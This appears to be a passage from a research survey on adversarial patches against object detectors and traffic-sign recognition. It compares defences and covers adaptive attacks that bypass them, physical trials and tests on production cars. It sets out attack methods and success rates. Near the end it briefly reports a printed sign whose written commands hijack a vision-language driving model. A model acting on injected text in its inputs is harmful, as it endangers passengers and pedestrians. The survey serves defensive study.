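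*IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) presents incremental patch generation, a faster way to produce many different patches. The method computes a patch on a small random sample of images, saves it, and continues from that patch with a new sample. It produced 25 patches in about 113 hours, whereas the usual method took 49 hours for one. Its patches were slightly weaker on average, causing a YOLOv5 detector to miss 60.0% of objects instead of 66.9%.

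Lee and colleagues then trained the detector on a mixture of clean images and images with 50 of these patches. Average precision on clean images barely changed, from 47.0% to 46.8%. The share of objects missed under attack fell from 62.1% to 16.2% for patches used in training. When they computed new patches against the trained detector, the share was 58.8%, almost no improvement.

Much of the gain seems to come from the detector getting better at finding covered objects. Patches of random noise caused it to miss 52.5% of objects before training and 17.8% after. Average precision was much higher on images with familiar patches (75.5%) than on clean images, so the two tests probably differ in more than the patches. Even so, the contrast between familiar and new patches fits Metzen and colleagues' warning about training on a fixed set.

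### Nine defences against the same 94 patches

Researchers usually test their own defence with attacks, patch sizes and measures they chose themselves. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine uncertified and two certified defences under the same conditions. The study used 13 attacks to compute 94 patches for 11 detectors, including several YOLO versions, Faster R-CNN and a transformer. Adding each patch to 1,000 photographs gave 94,000 images. Most of the attacks are designed to hide people from the detector, with a patch on every person in the picture. Others make the detector report a person where there is none.

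The comparison measures average precision for people, the attack's success rate, computing time, and the overlap between the area a defence removes and the true patch. The table gives average precision across the detectors for hiding attacks not adapted to the defence. The last column gives the lowest value for any combination of attack and detector. The clean figures come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

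| Defence | Clean images | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 30.7% | not given |
| NutNet | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | 92.7% | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| Local gradients smoothing | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% |
| Adyolo | 92.7% | 63.1% | 26.6% |
| SAC | 92.7% | 60.9% | 20.6% |
| Jedi | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% |
| Zmask | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% |
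| DIFFender | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard are nearly equal on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case result. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for most uses, while NutNet is among the fastest. DIFFender came last, but this is weak evidence against the method because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild parts of it.

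Some earlier work ranked defences by how accurately they locate patches, which gives a different order from ranking them by how often attacks succeed. NAPGuard's masks match the patches best, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet, whose masks are only average. A defence can disable a patch without covering it exactly, and masking an extra strip of background may do little harm.

The ranking of defences also depends on which patches they were trained on. SAC's average precision against a patch design called AdvCloak rose from 4.2% to 71.3% after retraining on the new data set, which did not include AdvCloak. NAPGuard's rose from 52.2% to 73.2%, but Adyolo's only from 18.3% to 22.4%. NAPGuard's good results may be partly due to its original training data, which Byrd Victorica and colleagues point out included a patch from T-SEA, one of the attacks in the comparison. *The Unseen Adversaries*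 (2026) still describes the lack of patch data sets as a significant limit on defences.

Patches that look like a dog or another natural image get past most defences. Against one such attack, SAC left average precision unchanged at 73.5% and PAD raised it by about 10 points. Zheng and colleagues argue that these patches get through because they differ from the examples on which the defences rely. Earlier researchers blamed a lack of fine detail, but Zheng and colleagues found about as much of it in natural-looking patches as in noisy ones. Natural-looking patches are also weaker, so a defence has less to recover. Without any defence, average precision was above 70% under the natural-looking attacks and between 34% and 44% under three noisier ones.

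### Why SAC failed and PAD held up

None of the attacks in the table takes the defence into account. When Zheng and colleagues adapted the attacks to the defences, SAC was easy to bypass and PAD remained relatively robust. They present these results only as a graph.

SAC (Segment and Complete) trains a segmentation network on example patches and removes the regions it marks. An attacker with a copy of SAC can follow gradients through both that network and the object detector to look for a patch that the segmentation network misses but that still disrupts the detector. *IAP* (2025) reports that a barely visible patch got past SAC in every test, while the best of the other patch attacks succeeded in 11.6% of tests.

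PAD needs no examples of patches. It looks for regions that differ from their surroundings in both content and appearance, then outlines them with Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model. Zheng and colleagues could not obtain gradients through this process, so they instead required the patch to resemble its surroundings, which limits the patterns available to the attacker.

This leaves two explanations for PAD's result. Patches may need to stand out from their surroundings to be effective, in which case PAD relies on a cue that attackers cannot easily remove. Alternatively, the attack on PAD may have been weaker than the one on SAC. This is a serious possibility, because PatchZero's accuracy fell by 20 points once Xu and colleagues found a way around its missing gradient. DIFFender's relative resistance may also reflect a weak attack, because Zheng and colleagues attribute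 it to randomness that makes the attack hard to compute.

Jedi and Zmask also held up well against adaptive attacks, although both did poorly against ordinary ones. Jedi looks for high entropy (dense, irregular detail) and Zmask for unusually strong activations, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without these properties is much less effective. But they tested these two defences, along with SAC, DIFFender and NutNet, by reusing the adaptive attacks that each defence's designers had proposed. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that their attack on SpaNN reduced Jedi's detection rate well below what Jedi's designers had reported under adaptive attack, even though it did not target Jedi. The designers' attack was therefore too weak to show how far Jedi's detection rate could drop.

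### Genuine objects removed by mistake

A defence that removes anything unusual could also remove a small sign or a patterned shirt. Average results on clean images suggest that this is uncommon. SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard barely lowered the detectors' average scores, while PAD lowered them by 1.3 points and DIFFender by about 6. Some detectors lost more, including YOLOv7, which lost 5 points with PAD, and the transformer detector, which lost 16 with DIFFender. Zheng and colleagues found that NutNet and local gradients smoothing tend to mistake background for patches.

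PAD made more serious errors on photographs taken with a phone. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and recorded 540 frames at different distances, angles and light levels. PAD found the patches but often removed people as well, and several defences that had scored lower than PAD on the digital images now scored higher. In tests on scenes without people, PAD and NutNet eliminated every false detection of a person caused by a patch, but these tests could not measure whether a defence also erases real people.

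PatchZero wrongly marked about 5 in a million pixels on clean aerial photographs. If Xu and colleagues counted every pixel, that is one pixel in every three images. PatchZero also lowered average precision on clean PASCAL VOC images from 49.2% to 48.4%. SpaNN's overall accuracy with single patches on ImageNet implies false alarms on at most 6.8% of clean images. The rate in use could be higher, because the test left out photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, and those may include more unusual scenes.

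Neither Xu and colleagues nor Byrd Victorica and colleagues measured false alarms separately for small or highly textured objects, and Zheng and colleagues' clean test covers only people. The closest measurement for small objects comes from Metzen and colleagues, who trained a YOLOv3 detector on the Bosch Small Traffic Lights data set. Meta adversarial training lowered the share of real lights found in clean images only from 47% to 45%. Under attack, the detector found 42% to 43% of real lights after meta training, compared with 37% after ordinary training. Average precision, which also counts false lights, was 41% on clean images with either kind of training. A patch reduced it to 9% after ordinary training but only to 38% after the best version of meta training.

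Suppression can do far more harm when it is applied to every image instead of only suspicious ones. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) tested a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, using an ordinary picture of a robot gripper as the patch. In one setting, the robot completed 30.4% of its tasks with no defence, 46.4% when the defence suppressed patch-related features only after detecting an attack, and none when it suppressed them constantly. The result shows that features that respond to a patch can also be essential to the task, although the model tested was not a convolutional classifier.

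### Choosing between a tested defence and a certificate

In Xu and colleagues' test on ImageNet, PatchZero had 55.5% accuracy under the strongest attack. PatchCleanser with a similar ResNet has a certified accuracy of 53.0% against a square patch of the same area. A slightly stronger attack would push PatchZero below the accuracy that PatchCleanser guarantees.

The guarantee is expensive. On the same graphics processor, PatchZero classified the 50,000 ImageNet test images in 12 minutes, and PatchCleanser took 758.

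In Zheng and colleagues' comparison, the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard also did worse than NutNet and PAD against an ordinary attack. With one T-SEA patch and YOLOv3, average precision was 87.4% for NutNet and 86.6% for PAD, but 69.2% for ObjectSeeker, which repeatedly hides part of the image, and 68.5% for DetectorGuard. With three patches, NutNet and PAD stayed above 80%, but Zheng and colleagues give no result for the certified methods. ObjectSeeker's computation grows exponentially with the number of patches. NutNet and PAD therefore look better against attackers who reuse a known patch, but these figures don't cover patches designed against the defence.

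*PBCAT* (2025) points out that most defences against physical attacks cover only patches, the simplest form, whereas an attacker can also print an adversarial texture. A texture that covers a whole garment falls outside both kinds of defence, because it leaves no small region to remove and exceeds the size limit that the certificates assume.

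## Physical trials and tests of commercial systems

In a digital attack, the attacker sets the exact pixel values the network receives. With a printed patch, the printer, the light in the scene, the lens and the camera's software each change the pattern before it reaches the network.

### What a camera leaves of a patch

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. Cameras add noise and blur, adjust the exposure and usually compress the image, which removes fine detail. Printing and photographing an image would erase a change of one or two brightness levels. According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), physical attacks therefore typically need much larger changes than digital ones.

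*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) approximates the effect of light on a patch P as αP + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, black (0) becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.6, so the patch loses half its contrast. A camera viewing the patch from 60 degrees to one side also records it at half its width.

Distance removes the most detail. Suppose a camera with a 60-degree field of view takes images 1,280 pixels wide, and a 76 cm wide stop sign has a 10-inch (25 cm) square patch on it.

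| Distance | Width of sign in pixels | Width of patch in pixels | Pixels in patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 168 | 56 | 3,170 |
| 10 m | 84 | 28 | 790 |
| 30 m | 28 | 9 | 90 |
| 50 m | 17 | 6 | 30 |

The patch covers the same share of the sign at any distance, but at 50 metres only its coarsest features remain visible. Attackers prepare for this by averaging over many sizes, angles and brightness levels when they search for a patch, as Brown and colleagues did for universal patches.

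### Stop-sign stickers and a cardboard square

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a classifier would read it as a speed limit sign. They had full access to two small convolutional networks. LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, had 91% test accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mostly on German signs, had 95.7%.

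In the stationary test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. The stickers made LISA-CNN classify the sign as the chosen speed limit in all 15 photographs, and GTSRB-CNN in 12. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of these frames with LISA-CNN and 87.5% with GTSRB-CNN. The researchers expected a self-driving car to take a majority vote over several frames, and at these rates the chosen speed limit would easily win.

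However, the researchers cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit in only about 70% of cases for LISA-CNN and 60% for GTSRB-CNN, although the label was still wrong in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. A car's software also has to find the sign before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that leading detectors of the time still recognised these signs, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019). Eykholt's team later adapted the method to attack detectors.

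Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch to hide people from YOLOv2, a convolutional object detector. Their search minimised

L = a·L_nps + b·L_tv + L_obj.

L_nps measures how far the patch's colours are from printable ones, and L_tv measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. L_obj is the detector's highest score for the presence of any object, and a and b are fixed weights. An alternative loss that lowered both L_obj and the score for "person" produced one patch that resembled a teddy bear, and the detector then reported a teddy bear.

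When Thys and colleagues digitally added their best adversarial patch to photographs of pedestrians, YOLOv2 found only 26.5% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise it still found 87.1%, so covering part of the body explains little of the drop. In a physical trial, they filmed people holding a printed patch about 40 cm wide. They report that it worked quite well when held in the right position, but they give no success rate. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

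### Whether success falls outside the digital setting

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) compared digital and printed versions of the same patches. The researchers computed 60 patches to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers then took 1,011 phone photographs of the printed patches in public places. The table shows how often each patch worked on the detector it was designed for.

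| Detector | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

Success fell in every case, partly because the photographed patches were smaller. They typically covered about 2% of the image, while the digital ones covered 5% to 25%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than 10% of the image, the chosen object appeared in 7% of digital images and 15% of photographs. The rate for any false object still fell, from 80% in digital images to 41% in photographs. Printing and photography therefore seem to weaken the attack, but by less than the overall drop in success.

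The rates at which detectors reported any false object also need a control. Detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, and they might sometimes label an ordinary coloured card the same way. APRICOT has no photographs of such cards.

Hingun and colleagues added patches to photographs digitally instead of printing them, so that they could test far more scenes. Their benchmark contains 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs, each with its own settings for perspective and light, which a program uses to draw a patch onto the sign. The researchers checked the method against 44 photographs of signs with real patches.

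The next table compares results on these signs with results from a simpler test that pastes a standard drawing of a sign onto a random background. An attack succeeds if the detector misses or mislabels a sign it recognised without the patch. DINO here is a transformer-based detector, not one of the DINOv2 or DINOv3 models.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN, simple | Faster R-CNN, realistic | YOLOF, simple | YOLOF, realistic | DINO, simple | DINO, realistic |
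|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% | 88.6% | 38.9% | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% | 56.1% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 72.6% | 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% | 100% | 86.1% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test overstates the attack's success for every detector and patch size, most of all for small patches. Lighting was an important reason. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, success rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. In the simple test, the attacker also computed the patch on the same drawing used for testing, whereas real signs of one type vary. The gap in success therefore reflects this variation as well as the difference in realism.

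Adversarial training lowered the success rate of the smallest patch against Faster R-CNN from 39.2% to 5.1%, but two large patches still succeeded against the adversarially trained YOLOF in 64.3% of cases. Hingun and colleagues' suggestion that this defence may be enough against real patches is therefore too optimistic for large ones.

*AdvScene* (2026) points out that benchmarks built from fixed images can't track one patch as a camera moves through a scene. A car approaching a sign takes many images of it, and the outcome depends on how the car's software combines them.

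### Four production cars

Earlier tests on commercial vehicles covered one model each. For example, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one car's system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They chose the four from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, all from model years 2023 or 2024. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they don't say which four they tested or which car gave which result.

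Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks that use stickers on real signs. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which makes five pairs of car and sign. They tried three published attacks on each pair. They had no access to the cars' own models, so they computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave 30 combinations, and they made three drives for each.

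The drives took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The cars approached the sign at 5 miles an hour from about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the sign every time.

| Attack | Success on unfamiliar models, original papers | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
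| RP2, from Eykholt's team | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked. Each hid the stop sign on all three drives from the car that recognised both kinds of sign. No attack hid the speed-limit sign from that car. FTE had the best published record, including a success against an unnamed commercial vehicle, but it failed on all four cars. Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers.

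The original papers report an average success rate of 51.6%, but this isn't directly comparable with 6.67% because it measures how often research models failed on individual images. The sample is also small, and an attack that failed in all three drives could still have a true success rate of up to about 63% at the usual 95% confidence level. Wang and colleagues also had to reconstruct all three attacks because the original teams hadn't published their code, though the reconstructions performed about as well as the originals or better on research models.

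### Why one detection can defeat a hiding attack

Wang and colleagues then found that some cars store a sign's location. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars behaved in every trial as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for at most three seconds.

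In such a car, a hiding attack has to work throughout the approach, because the car displays a sign after a single detection. An appearing attack, which makes the car report a sign that doesn't exist, needs to work only once. Under the majority vote that Eykholt and colleagues expected, either attack would have to work in most of the classified frames.

The usual measure averages an attack's success over all images or distances. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. Its average is 50%, but as a hiding attack it never succeeds, and as an appearing attack it always does. Wang and colleagues therefore propose two new measures:

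SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)) for hiding attacks,

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt)) for appearing attacks.

A car approaches a sign over a distance d, divided into n equal segments, and the attack has success rate fᵢ in segment i. The car travels at speed v and needs at least time t to store a sign, so it has d/(vt) separate chances to store it. With three chances and a success rate of 80% at each, a hiding attack, which must succeed every time, works in 0.8³ = 51% of approaches. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once, so it works in 1 − 0.2³ = 99%.

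The next table gives the hiding measure for printed attacks on research models that the attacker had full access to. Wang and colleagues measured success outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, then calculated SysHA for several driving speeds and storage times.

| Attack | Average success | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

FTE's success rate between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would probably store the sign in memory, was only 3.1%, below its overall average. On six models that the attacker had no access to, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. Under the new measure, the appearing version of SIB scored 64.2% on those models, compared with 12.4% for the hiding version.

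The formulas treat each chance as independent, but a patch that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely to fool it at 19, so SysHA probably understates how often hiding attacks succeed. In the car tests, attacks within each combination also either always succeeded or always failed, which suggests that those outcomes are strongly linked.

Stored sign locations don't fully explain why most attacks on the cars failed. The one car that didn't store signs withstood all six combinations, while the car that was vulnerable did store them. Wang and colleagues call the storage only a potential major factor.

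The slow driving may also have affected the results. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 miles an hour, but less than 4 seconds at 30. If the car has one chance to detect the sign each second, and the attack works at 90% of those chances, the formula gives a 9% probability that the sign stays hidden throughout the approach at the lower speed and 68% at the higher. The attacks might therefore work better in normal traffic against cars that store signs.

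### Why a car test says little about convolution

A test of the whole system measures whether it shows the driver the right sign in time, which is what matters to the driver, but it rarely shows how much convolution contributed to the result. Wang and colleagues don't know whether the cars' models are convolutional, or what receptive fields or pooling they use. The one vulnerable car might have an unusual architecture, less varied training data or a stricter threshold for reporting a stop sign.

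The outcome also depends on other parts of the system, since a car may combine camera detections over time, look up signs on a map or use other sensors. Wang and colleagues could rule out maps, because no map would list signs placed temporarily on a rooftop. They also found no evidence in the manufacturers' documents that the tested brands combine the camera with other sources when reading signs.

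A better test of convolution would be to record one set of approaches and run the images through two networks that differ only in architecture, each followed by the same tracking and storage software. Trials with known networks, such as those by Eykholt and colleagues, come closer to this, but they don't include the car's other systems.

### Road and aerial trials since 2025

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used fake signs made with an image generator to test appearing attacks on cars, which Wang and colleagues did not do. The researchers drove two commercial vehicles past each sign ten times and cleared the stored location before every drive. The cars displayed the false speed limit or "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of drives. The drives all took place on one sunny afternoon, but the high rate fits the prediction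 that appearing attacks are easier against systems that store signs.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a patch printed on a sheet of A4 paper and attached to a pedestrian's chest. A phone filmed the person from inside a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector found the person with more than 90% confidence when they held blank paper, but missed them completely when they wore the patch. The test used a research detector, not the car's own system, and the researchers note that they couldn't fully control the light, background or position.

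*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests for often reporting isolated successes that show little about a patch's limits. Its protocol displays different patches on screens in a controlled setting, takes the detector's highest score in each image, and averages these scores. This makes patches easier to compare but leaves out the effects of printing errors.

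Even a large patch covers few pixels in an aerial image. With the camera in the earlier example, a patch one metre wide on a car roof is only 11 pixels wide from a height of 100 metres. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) describes an earlier trial of printed patches that found the attack much harder to carry out than previous work had suggested. It also cites a study by Woo and Lee that found a large gap between digital and physical success in aerial vehicle detection. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still treats such attacks as an important security problem. A patch on the ground near the target can also suppress detection.

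### Demonstrations and actual misuse

The University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots* (2026) that black-and-white stripes can make a system misjudge the distance to an obstacle. Repeated patterns interfere with the software that estimates depth, which is a different task from recognising objects.

Other attacks use signs with written commands. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes one that succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM, a driving model that processes both images and language. It worked because the model treated the words on a sign as an instruction. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, writes that this isn't necessarily a danger to existing autonomous vehicles yet. He also argues that hiding a stop sign has limited effect because a self-driving car would still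 sense cross traffic and brake. But that helps only if the car senses the traffic in time, and it doesn't help a driver who relies on the sign display.

According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026), a hacker covered a Toyota in a wrap, and Flock surveillance cameras already in use no longer recognised it as a car. A test on one vehicle can't establish how often the cameras fail, and a full wrap is a much larger change than a patch.

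These are all tests or demonstrations, and none documents a patch being used to cause a crash or commit a crime. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A camera that misses a person usually leaves no record of the miss, and a car may miss a stop sign because of glare, dirt or an ordinary error. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to look like graffiti, so even an investigator who saw the sign might not suspect an attack.
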